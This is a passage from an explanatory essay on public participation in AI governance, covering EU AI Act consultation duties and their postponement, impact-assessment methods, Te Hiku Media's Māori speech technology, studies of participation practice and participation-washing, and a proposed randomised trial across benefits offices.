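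Other parts of the Act require organisations to inform people, which is only the third rung of Arnstein's ladder. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, employers must tell workers and their representatives before they use a high-risk system at work. Organisations must also tell people when certain high-risk systems make, or help to make, decisions about them. This second duty could help claimants to become what Dewey called a public, because they would at least learn that a score exists.

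Employees may have stronger rights under other laws. *Recital 92*, as published by the Future of Life Institute, confirms that the Act does not affect existing duties to inform and consult workers. A German works council can therefore still bring in an expert and refuse to agree to software that monitors staff.

| Provision | What the organisation must do | When | If people object | Applies from |
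|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 35(9) | Seek the views of people whose data it will use, where appropriate | Before it uses the data | It may go ahead, but guidance asks for written reasons | 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 27 | Assess risks to the groups affected; consulting them is optional | Before first use | It may go ahead | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 26(7) | Tell workers and their representatives | Before use at work | It may go ahead unless national law gives them more power | 2 December 2027 for most workplace systems |
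| AI Act, Article 26(11) | Tell people that the system helps to decide about them | No time stated | It may go ahead | 2 December 2027 |

None of these provisions entitles people to payment for their time or to an adviser. The Act requires organisations to support AI literacy, but only among their staff and others who operate systems for them. Anyone can complain to the authorities that an organisation has broken the Act, but ignoring the advice of the people affected does not break it.

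### Why the duties have not started

The assessment and the duties to inform people were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), took effect six days before that and postponed them until December 2027. For systems that count as high-risk because they are part of regulated products, such as medical devices, the date is August 2028. As of December 2026, no organisation has to carry out an Article 27 assessment, and nobody can yet trace any of the four kinds of change to one.

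A system already on the market when the rules begin need not comply unless its design changes significantly, though public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that the exemption depends on when the first copy went on sale. A city could apparently buy a benefits tool in 2029 and still have until August 2030 to comply, if the vendor had sold the same unchanged product to another city before December 2027.

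The delay occurred because technical standards were late, many countries had not set up their supervisory authorities, and lawmakers feared that compliance would cost much more without them. But these reasons apply less to consultation than to product testing, because officials can invite twenty claimants to a meeting without a technical standard.

The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), a civil-liberties group, objects in *AI Omnibus* that lawmakers made such large changes without a proper impact assessment or public consultation. The amending law refers to consultations with stakeholders, but the advisory forum meant to give outside groups influence over how the Act works did not exist until June 2026. According to ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum*, that was too late for the forum to discuss the amendments. About a fifth of the forum's members (36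 of 174) are non-profit organisations.

The amendments also let an organisation refer to its data protection assessment, or copy parts of it, in the other assessment instead of writing everything again. If the benefits office has already asked claimants for their views under the GDPR, it can reuse their answers. If it hasn't, the new wording doesn't require it to ask.

The EU's AI Office must provide a template for the rights assessment. If the template included questions about whom the organisation had consulted and what it had changed as a result, the supervisory authority would at least see when they were left blank. ENNHRI also asked for public consultation on the template.

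The GDPR may change too. EU member states agreed their position on amending it in October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), but they still had to negotiate the final text (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*).

### Assessments that include the people affected

Other assessment methods give participation a larger role than the AI Act, which only suggests it in a recital. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted one called HUDERIA in November 2024. It covers risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It has four steps, in which an organisation analyses the setting where it will use a system, engages with the people affected, assesses how serious and likely the harms are, and plans how to prevent or remedy them. But HUDERIA is guidance, so organisations don't have to use it.

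Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, who helped to develop HUDERIA, have written a similar method for British civil servants. In their workbook, *AI Sustainability in Practice Part Two* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023), a project team completes a *stakeholder impact assessment* before it builds a system, after it has tested the model, and while the system is in use. The team also sets dates for checking the system again.

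The first question is whether AI is the right solution, given the problem, the available data and the existing methods. The next is how the team defines the outcome the system predicts, and whether that definition is fair and widely acceptable. In Allegheny County, a team answering this question with parents present would have had to defend predicting whether a judge would remove a child from home. Article 27, by contrast, applies after someone has chosen the system's purpose.

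Even so, the team fills in the form and decides how much to involve outsiders. Leslie and colleagues acknowledge that the assessment is not compulsory, unlike the accompanying data protection assessment. *Proposing PaFRIA* tries to combine the two approaches in a participatory version of the Article 27 assessment, which a public body could use voluntarily before the legal duty begins.

A method from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, ties participation to developers' access to data. In 2022 the institute published an *algorithmic impact assessment* for the National Health Service (NHS) in England. Companies and researchers who wanted to train AI on a planned national collection of medical scans would have to complete the assessment before a committee decided whether to give them the data.

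Applicants would first answer questions about their project's purpose, its benefits and the people it might harm. NHS staff would screen the applications, and the remaining applicants would present their projects at a workshop, where patients and other members of the public would discuss what could go well or badly. Afterwards each applicant would revise the assessment and send it to the committee. The NHS would publish the completed assessments, and successful applicants would update theirs as the project changed.

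Suppose a company wants to build a model that moves urgent chest scans to the front of the queue. A hospital has 100 patients' scans waiting, ten of them from patients with cancer, and reads 25 scans a day. The model moves 20 scans forward, including those of eight of the patients with cancer. On average, those eight get their results about a day and a half sooner, while the two it misses wait about ten hours longer.

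The company might present this as an obvious gain. A patient at the workshop could ask what happens the next day, when new urgent scans arrive and push the same two people back again. The company could then promise that no scan will wait more than four days. A team focused on accuracy might have missed the problem.

The workshop would come before the model's training, when changes are still easy to make, and the committee could refuse to give the data to an applicant who had ignored a serious concern. This gives participants more leverage than Article 27 does. They would still be advisers in Arnstein's terms, because they would have no vote on the application and the applicant would already have chosen the problem.

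The NHS announced a trial when the institute published the method. The publication only described a design, so it shows none of the four kinds of change. But the method would be fairly easy to test well, because every applicant writes an assessment before the workshop and revises it afterwards. Independent reviewers could count the serious risks identified in each version without knowing which was which. They could then check whether the applicants' finished software included the promised changes.

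### Participation with "teeth"

Most of these methods leave the organisation free to decide whom to invite and which comments to use. Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024), in *Beyond Participatory AI*, argue that this freedom is wrong even when the organisation behaves well. They borrow the idea from political philosophy that people are dominated if they live at the mercy of somebody else's will. A kind dictator may treat his subjects well, but they have no guarantee that he will continue. Similarly, if a developer can stop listening at any moment, participants depend on the developer's goodwill.

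They also compare voluntary participation with voluntary codes of ethics. Every company might be better off if all of them consulted the public properly, but each can save money by leaving the effort to others. A legal duty would remove that advantage.

Such a duty is hard to write because hospitals differ even within one country, so a law can't list the right patients for every medical program. Maas and Moreno Inglés therefore propose that the law require each design process to include an independent person or body trained in participation, who would suggest whom to include and check what happened to their comments. Developers would have to disclose what they heard and how they used it, and participants could contest the result.

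This proposal supplies much of what Article 27 lacks, but its effect would depend heavily on who appointed and paid the independent person. Someone hired by the developer would have a reason not to cause trouble. The proposal also doesn't say whether participants could stop a project. Maas and Moreno Inglés think real control requires being able to refuse. Amsterdam's Participation Council had a legal right to be heard, but the city still tried its fraud algorithm after the council's members told it to stop.

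The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, to whom they reply, doubts that participation is worth the time and money it takes, and argues that it can lead to worse decisions. He accepts that these drawbacks may be justified where power is coercive, but argues that AI creates no new coercion, since a court or welfare office was already coercive before it used AI.

Maas and Moreno Inglés answer that AI coerces people in a broader sense, because nobody in a modern society can opt out of it. This seems too broad, since nobody can easily opt out of electricity or banking either, and few people think every decision about those needs a public meeting. A simpler reply for the cases that matter most is that if a welfare office already has coercive power over claimants, they have a strong claim to influence how it uses that power, with or without AI. Himmelreich's argument is more persuasive for a program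 that recommends films.

### The case for a "right to AI"

Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue for a much wider "right to AI", which would let people help decide what AI systems are for, what data they use and how much risk is acceptable. Existing rights, such as the right to an explanation, mostly help one person understand or correct one decision. They model their proposal on the "right to the city" that the French philosopher Henri Lefebvre argued for in 1968, meaning that residents should shape their city together instead of leaving it to planners and markets.

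They give four reasons. Decisions that affect the public are legitimate only if the public is involved in making them. Models trained on large datasets can fail to reflect the values of minorities. A few companies that filter what everyone reads could narrow the range of what people think. And the public produces much of the data, so it should share control over it.

Mushkani and colleagues also regard AI as infrastructure, because it affects most of society, plays an essential part in daily life and needs collective management. But this comparison does not settle who should manage AI, since residents usually leave decisions about water treatment to a water company and to inspectors appointed by the governments they elect. They consider state control of AI but prefer participation, which they think better balances efficiency and democratic legitimacy.

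Their version of Arnstein's ladder has four levels. At the lowest, people are consumers who can fill in a feedback form. At the second, companies use some public input but keep control, as Anthropic and OpenAI did when they asked people about rules for chatbots. Governments have control at the third level, and citizens have it at the highest. Local AI councils, public audits and jointly managed data would help people reach that level.

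For people to have a legal right to be consulted, somebody must have a duty to consult them, and a court or authority must be able to enforce it. This is fairly easy to imagine for a city's benefits tool, but with a chatbot used by a billion people, it is much harder to say who could sue whom or what a judge could order. For now, the proposal is more useful as a goal than as a draft law.

### A Māori broadcaster's own speech technology

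Ownership is another route to participation, because people who own a system can discuss it without being invited. Maas and Moreno Inglés argue that participation will remain weak while a few large companies own the data and computing power. They suggest exploring cooperatives owned by workers and users, and other forms of collective ownership at the smallest practical scale, which could range from a neighbourhood to the whole world. These suggestions are general, but a small broadcaster in New Zealand has done something similar.

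Te Hiku Media is a non-profit radio and online broadcaster owned by several Māori tribes around Kaitaia, near the northern tip of New Zealand. Over decades it had recorded many elders who grew up speaking *te reo Māori*, the Māori language, and it wanted software to transcribe the recordings so that learners could search them. To train the software, it needed people to read sentences aloud. In 2018 it asked Māori groups to compete to record the most, and about 2,500 people contributed more than 300 hours of speech in ten days.

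The broadcaster then built its own speech recognition system. Nvidia, whose chips and software it used, reported in 2024 that the system was 92% accurate at transcribing *te reo* and 82% accurate when speakers mixed it with English. If these figures are the percentage of words transcribed correctly, the transcript of a 1,000-word interview would contain about 80 errors, or 180 if the speaker switched between languages. A learner could probably still find the right passage, but an editor would have to correct the text before publishing it.

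Te Hiku refused to sell the recordings to technology companies. It shares data under a *kaitiakitanga* licence, named after the Māori idea of guardianship. The broadcaster looks after the data for the people it came from and does not claim to own it. Anyone who wants to use the data must ask, respect Māori customs and ensure that Māori benefit. The licence prohibits uses such as surveillance and discrimination.

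This case most clearly shows two of the four kinds of change. A Māori organisation chose the problem the system was meant to solve and decided how it was designed, and it decides who may use the data. This is close to the top of Arnstein's ladder, although the 2,500 people who contributed their voices did not each get a vote. The transcription figures don't show whether more people now learn the language or speak it at home.

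Other communities would find this hard to copy. Te Hiku already had an archive, technical staff and the trust of the people it asked for recordings. It still relied on another company's chips. A licence also binds only those who accept it, and a company can train a model on Māori speech that it finds elsewhere on the internet.

The approach works best where a community holds data that others want. Speakers of a language can refuse to record their voices for a company. Benefit claimants have no such bargaining power, because they must give their records to the benefits office to be paid.

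## What reviews and larger studies find

Few AI projects give people as much power as Te Hiku Media has over its speech software. In most published projects, researchers or companies ask people for their views once and then make the main decisions themselves. There is much less evidence on whether participation improves systems, and the best of it comes from older research on office software and environmental policy.

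### How much participants usually decide

Delgado and colleagues read 80 research papers that described a participatory approach to designing an AI system and interviewed 12 of the papers' authors. They recorded who took part and what those people could influence.

| What happened | Projects (out of 80) |
|---|---|
| Participants influenced the user interface, such as how the system explains its results | 80 |
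| Project leaders chose the participants | 74 |
| The same people took part more than once | 18 |
| Participants helped to shape the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Participants had a say in the model, such as the factors it uses or the score that triggers a decision | 8 |
| Community members took part from beginning to end | 3 |
| Participants could rule out AI | 0 |

The zero is partly due to how the reviewers chose papers. They looked for work on designing AI systems, so they probably would not have included a project in which residents rejected AI at the first meeting. This selection method doesn't explain why so few participants helped decide what a system was for. One interviewee admitted that "when I say participatory, I mean two hours", but thought this was better than nothing.

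By contrast, *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026), a newer catalogue of 131 projects, reports that people took part in defining the problem in 85 of them. Many of the 131 come from *Frameworks, Methods and Shared Tasks*, an earlier review of 95 projects by Magana Arango and Shilton. But Mushkani included only projects with a documented way for people to influence decisions, and left out those that merely tested a product on its users. The searches were mainly in English and German, and four countries account for 71 of the projects. The catalogue therefore shows that early participation is possible, but not that it is common. Even in these projects, people seldom took part in training the model (16) or developing it (9).

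Some early participation also takes place without a real system to influence. Lupetti, Zaga and Cila (2026), in *Participatory AI Justice in HCI*, searched for design research on participation and social justice, and narrowed 202 articles to 26. Eighteen of these focused on defining the problem, but many of the 26 produced ideas, methods or criticism instead of a working system. People may therefore have the most say over a system's purpose when nobody has yet committed money to building it. Participants also seldom came from organisations that communities run themselves. The Norwegian metalworkers had such an organisation, which could negotiate for them after the researchers left.

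Recruitment helps to explain who is missing. Of the 37 projects that Kim and colleagues examined, researchers started the recruitment in 24 and participants in five. More projects recruited people who would use the system (24) or supply its data (23) than people it would make decisions about (14). All five researchers whom Kim and colleagues interviewed relied heavily on personal contacts. This is understandable, since strangers often ignored their emails, but it favours groups that already know someone at a university.

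### Official advice and company practice

Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, compared what companies do with what official bodies and campaigners recommend. They collected 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, such as the United Nations and Amnesty International, excluding any written by companies. Of these organisations, 26 recommended participation as a way to give people outside the company more power over decisions. The same number thought it would help developers understand the setting in which people use a system, and 22 thought it would help them anticipate risks.

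The researchers then surveyed 130 people who work on AI and interviewed ten of them. Only 11% of respondents said they involved people in order to give those affected some control. The most common motive, at 58%, was to understand people's needs, by which the interviewees mostly meant customers' needs.

| Group | Said their system affected this group | Had involved this group |
|---|---|---|
| People affected who do not use the system | 32% | 11% |
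| The general public | 28% | 4% |

Developers were not significantly more likely to involve a group if they expected their system to affect it. They mostly asked outsiders to test prototypes (42%) or usability (41%). By then the company had usually decided what the product was for. None of the ten interviewees had set a system's objectives with its users or other people it affected.

These percentages are rough. Kallina and colleagues recruited 99 of the 130 respondents through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. It had no filter for AI practitioners, so the researchers relied on people's own descriptions of their experience. Still, the difference between the percentages for affecting people and involving them is too large for small survey errors to explain.

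*Going public* (Groves, Peppin and colleagues, 2023) found that participation was not much better at the companies that build the most powerful models. It drew on 12 interviews, nine with people at AI companies and three with outside experts. The researchers looked for people interested in participation or responsible AI, who should have known of any good examples. The interviewees described scattered efforts that gave participants no power to decide and had little lasting effect on the company. The interviews ended in January 2023, before Anthropic and OpenAI asked the public about rules for their chatbots. Those exercises were much larger, but the companies still made the final decisions.

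### Why companies limit participation

Companies have several reasons for doing so little, some better than others. People told Groves and colleagues that cost was one. Yet the British data regulator paid its 36 jurors £18,000 in total, which a large AI company could easily afford. Staff time would add a good deal to that, especially if the company had to change its product afterwards. Cost is a more serious obstacle for a small start-up, or for a community group that isn't paid to attend.

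**Scale** is harder to deal with. A company with a billion users can't hold a workshop for all of them. It can draw a representative sample, but the sample may miss small groups, such as deaf students, as a citizens' jury can.

The **purpose** of participation is often unclear too. *Power to the People* (2022) notes that people disagree about what meaningful participation involves and what it should achieve. Groves and colleagues found that this was especially difficult for companies whose models aren't built for a specific use, which fits Suresh and colleagues' argument for letting people shape specific products.

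Concern for **secrecy** also discourages companies from using participation. Groves and colleagues found that companies had no incentive to be open about it. A company that publishes its methods may reveal its plans and be criticized for not doing enough. Participants could agree in writing to keep product details confidential for a limited time. Employers in Norway let a union's researchers study their planning systems, so businesses can sometimes share more than they expect.

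Some staff worry about exploiting participants, which is a fair concern if a company asks people in poverty to describe their worst experiences without pay and then uses what it learns to sell software. The company could pay them, let them choose what to discuss and tell them what it changed. Leaving them out would avoid exploiting them in the meeting, but the software could still harm them.

Managers may also fear what the people they consult will say. Eight of the ten people Kallina and colleagues interviewed said the findings could conflict with commercial interests, and seven mentioned conflicts with the personal beliefs of managers or colleagues. One described pressure to "try and get the answers that we want". Cheaper methods would not solve this problem, because managers object to the answers themselves.

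### Participation-washing

In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Mona Sloane and colleagues (2022) warn against *participation-washing*. It can make a decision look legitimate and, as Kim and colleagues point out, benefit designers at the participants' expense. For example, a taxi company might invite ten wheelchair users to try its booking app and put their photographs on its website, but leave the app and its service unchanged.

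Sloane and colleagues distinguish three forms of participation, which Lupetti, Harrington and colleagues (2026) summarise in *Participatory AI & Social Justice*. In *participation as work*, people produce or label the data that a model needs, often for little or no pay. In *participation as consultation*, designers hold short activities such as workshops. In *participation as justice*, designers and the people affected form a long partnership to deal with the causes of harm. A company may therefore be truthful in describing data labelling as participation even if the labellers have no say.

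*Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor, 2025) draws on interviews with 12 researchers, developers, activists and data workers who influence AI but mostly have no direct contract concerning a particular system. It argues that participation is meaningful only if people are informed, have consented and can affect what happens, in that order.

One interviewee moderated an online community without pay and knew that companies trained language models on it, but she could object only by leaving people she cared about. Another agreed to a moderation job that was described to her as slightly challenging, then had to watch gruesome videos of a war in her own country. A mental-health expert who labelled therapy sessions for an AI company could refuse any she found too distressing. Twelve interviews can't show how common each experience is, but the expert's case shows that a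 company can let people refuse a task without stopping the project.

Participation-washing need not be deliberate. A sincere researcher with two months' funding may produce much the same result as a marketing department that uses participation only for publicity. Corsi, Melis and colleagues add in *From inclusion to illusion* that participation in public policy can smooth over a conflict to the benefit of those already in power.

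An organisation can make participation-washing harder by announcing beforehand what participants may change and reporting afterwards what they did change. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) goes further and defines participation as documented influence that someone can link to a change in the system or its governance. This test is useful but slightly too strict, because it would not count the wheelchair users' work as participation if they studied the app carefully and found nothing wrong with it.

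### Office software and environmental decisions

Researchers have tested the benefits of user participation much more in ordinary business software than in AI. In *The Role of User Participation in Information Systems Development*, Jun He and William King (2008) combined 82 studies and found a minimal to moderate benefit. Participation improved users' attitudes and behaviour more than it improved productivity.

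*A systematic review on the relationship between user involvement and system success*, by Muneera Bano and Didar Zowghi (2015), covers 87 studies from 1980 to 2012. Involvement had a positive relationship with success in 52 of them (60%), a negative one in 12 (14%) and an uncertain one in 23 (26%). These results make it hard to argue that involving users always helps, although the count gives a small survey the same weight as a large one and doesn't show how big the benefits were.

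These findings apply best to AI that employees use themselves. The clerk who uses a payroll program and the company that pays for it both want it to work, but a parent and a child-welfare agency may not even agree on what "working" means. Most of this research concerns users, so it offers little guidance on people who never use the software. It also usually measures whether a system succeeded after an organisation had decided to build it, although the best result of participation may sometimes be a decision not to build.

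Environmental policy is closer in this respect, since a decision about a waste site affects everyone nearby. Thomas Beierle and Jerry Cayford coded 239 published cases of public participation in American environmental decisions for *Democracy in Practice* (2002). They found that success depended more on the process than on the type of issue or how bitter the conflict had been. Participation tended to go better when the agency was responsive and participants were motivated, deliberated well and had some control over the result.

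Jens Newig and colleagues (2023) compared 305 cases from 22 Western democracies in *Does stakeholder participation improve environmental governance?* They looked at the environmental standard of the resulting decisions, for example how well a plan protected a river. Giving participants real power was one of the most consistent predictors of a high standard. This supports Arnstein's emphasis on power, which she based on far fewer cases.

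This still doesn't prove that sharing power caused the improvement. Officials may share power mainly where people already agree on protecting the river, and those places would probably have produced good plans anyway. A strong plan may also leave the river dirty if nobody carries it out.

The lesson about power probably carries over to public agencies that use AI, because they also make decisions for many people with different values. It is less certain to apply to companies, which can move a product to another market or withdraw it. Software is also easier to change than a waste site. Residents could win good conditions for a screening tool and find three months later that the vendor had replaced the model, so they would also need some control after the launch. But *The urban right to AI* (2026) finds that participatory projects rarely include rights to contest decisions or audit the system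 once it is in use.

### Having a say and accepting the result

People often consider a decision fairer if they have had a say, even when it made no difference. *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (E. Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley, 1990) reports an experiment with 179 students. Some could give their opinion before the experimenter set their target for a work task, some only afterwards and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand rated the procedure as fairest, but those who spoke too late to change the target still rated it as fairer than those who never spoke did.

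A little control also makes people more willing to use an algorithm. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (2018) asked people to predict students' scores on a mathematics test, with a bonus for accuracy. Participants could use a statistical model or their own judgement. In one experiment, just under half chose the model when they had to accept its predictions exactly, compared with about 70% when they could adjust each prediction slightly. It made little difference whether the limit on adjustments was two, five or ten percentile points.

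This experiment gave people control over the model's results, whereas participatory ethics usually gives them a say in its design. Lingwei Cheng and Alexandra Chouldechova (2023) tested both kinds of control in *A Comparison between Process and Outcome Control*. People became more willing to use a model if they could choose the method that trained it, but not if they could choose the factors it used. In both studies, people were choosing a tool for making predictions, and a claimant whose benefits depend on the prediction might react very differently.

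Whether an algorithm decides in people's favour also strongly affects how fair they think it is. *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020) describes an experiment in which online workers read that an algorithm had examined their work history and decided for or against them. The descriptions also varied in how developers had built the algorithm and whether its error rates differed between demographic groups. Workers rated the algorithm as fairer when it favoured them, and this raised their ratings more than learning that it was heavily biased against some groups lowered them.

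Acceptance has some value, because people who trust a procedure may cooperate with it. But acceptance doesn't make a system more accurate, and it can make mistakes harder to correct.

Suppose a benefits office wrongly rejects 200 claims a year, and 30% of those claimants appeal. If every appeal succeeds, the office corrects 60 mistakes and leaves 140. The office then holds a popular consultation but doesn't change its software. If claimants now trust the system more and only 15% appeal, the office corrects 30 mistakes and leaves 170. A survey would show greater satisfaction, although 30 more people would be left without benefits they were owed.

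### Missing failures and missing comparisons

Most evidence on participatory AI comes from people writing about projects they organised, and they have more reason to publish a success than a failure. For example, participation might improve the design in 40 of 100 projects. If researchers wrote about 30 of those successes and only 15 of the other 60 projects, a reviewer would find 45 papers and calculate a success rate of 67% instead of 40%. A larger review would not correct this, because it would still leave out the unpublished projects.

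Few projects have a comparison group either. An organisation willing to invite its critics may also have better managers, more money or a less harmful product. Researchers cannot separate the effect of participation from these advantages without comparing the organisation with similar ones that consulted nobody. Even a close study of one city may not establish that effect, as the dispute over who deserves credit for ending Amsterdam's algorithm shows.

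Follow-up is usually short. Mushkani could find an end date for only 29 of the 131 projects, while 79 appeared to be active, though web pages can still list a project as active long after everyone has left. Three of the five researchers Kim and colleagues interviewed said that non-profit partners no longer used algorithms the researchers had handed over. An article written on the day of the handover would have missed this. Sometimes the partner had changed how it collected data, which made the algorithm useless.

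A project can benefit its partners even if the algorithm is later abandoned. Some partners gained money, better records or more influence with government, and one received useful help with administration although it never used the algorithm in its daily work. Evaluators would miss these benefits if they counted only the systems still running. Counting only finished systems also leaves out what happens to them later.

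Much of the evidence is also self-reported. Companies describe their own consultations, researchers describe how much power they shared, and participants rate their own learning, though these ratings can differ from what they learned. Delgado and colleagues' figures depend partly on which details the 80 papers include. Documents such as earlier drafts and meeting minutes would be better evidence, but few projects publish them.

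### A trial in 40 benefits offices

A national government could measure the effect of participation when it funds new software for local benefits offices. Suppose 40 offices want a tool to help staff choose which claims to check. The government randomly divides the offices into two groups before anyone writes a specification.

In 20 offices, claimants and caseworkers meet on six evenings with an independent adviser. They may recommend a tool, a different use of the money or no change at all, and the office must answer each recommendation in writing. The other 20 offices spend the same amount on a review by outside experts, who are equally free in what they recommend. This makes the comparison fairer, because extra money and attention might improve any plan.

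| Kind of change | What the researchers measure |
|---|---|
| In the participants | How many planted mistakes they find in an unfamiliar report, compared with applicants who were not drawn for a place |
| In the design | How many serious risks the final plan deals with, according to reviewers who don't know which group the office was in |
| In the decision | Whether the office buys a tool, restricts its use or rejects it |
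| In people's lives | The share of all claimants whom the office investigates without finding a problem, and how long claimants wait for payment |

The researchers should name one main measure in advance, because one measure in a long list may improve by chance. The number of needless investigations would be a good choice. The researchers should count investigations that caseworkers start as well as those the tool suggests, and follow the offices for two years. They must keep any office that rejects the tool in its original group, because dropping it would exclude the most important decision its participants could make.

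An office could eliminate needless investigations by investigating no one, so independent staff would check a random sample of the remaining claims for serious errors, including underpayments.

Forty offices would be enough to detect a fairly large effect. Suppose that offices needlessly investigate 8% of claimants on average, and that this share varies between them with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between the two groups is then:

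2 × √(1/20 + 1/20) ≈ 0.63 percentage points

The trial would have about an 80% chance of detecting a true fall of 1.8 percentage points (2.8 times the standard error). That is a fall from 8% to 6.2%, or about 90 fewer needless investigations for every 5,000 claimants. If each office's figure from the previous year explained half of the variation between offices, adjusting for it would let the researchers detect a difference of about 1.25 points, though they might still miss a smaller benefit.

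The meetings would not be very expensive. Paying 20 people €100 an evening would cost €12,000 per office, or €240,000 in all, about half of what Amsterdam estimated it spent on its algorithm. Advisers, the expert reviews and the research would cost extra.

The trial would not show which part of the process mattered most, such as the adviser or the written replies. It would also provide little evidence about chatbots, whose makers have no set of 40 similar offices to compare. But if the researchers published their plan before the draw and their results whatever the outcome, a finding that the meetings made no difference would be as easy to look up as a success.
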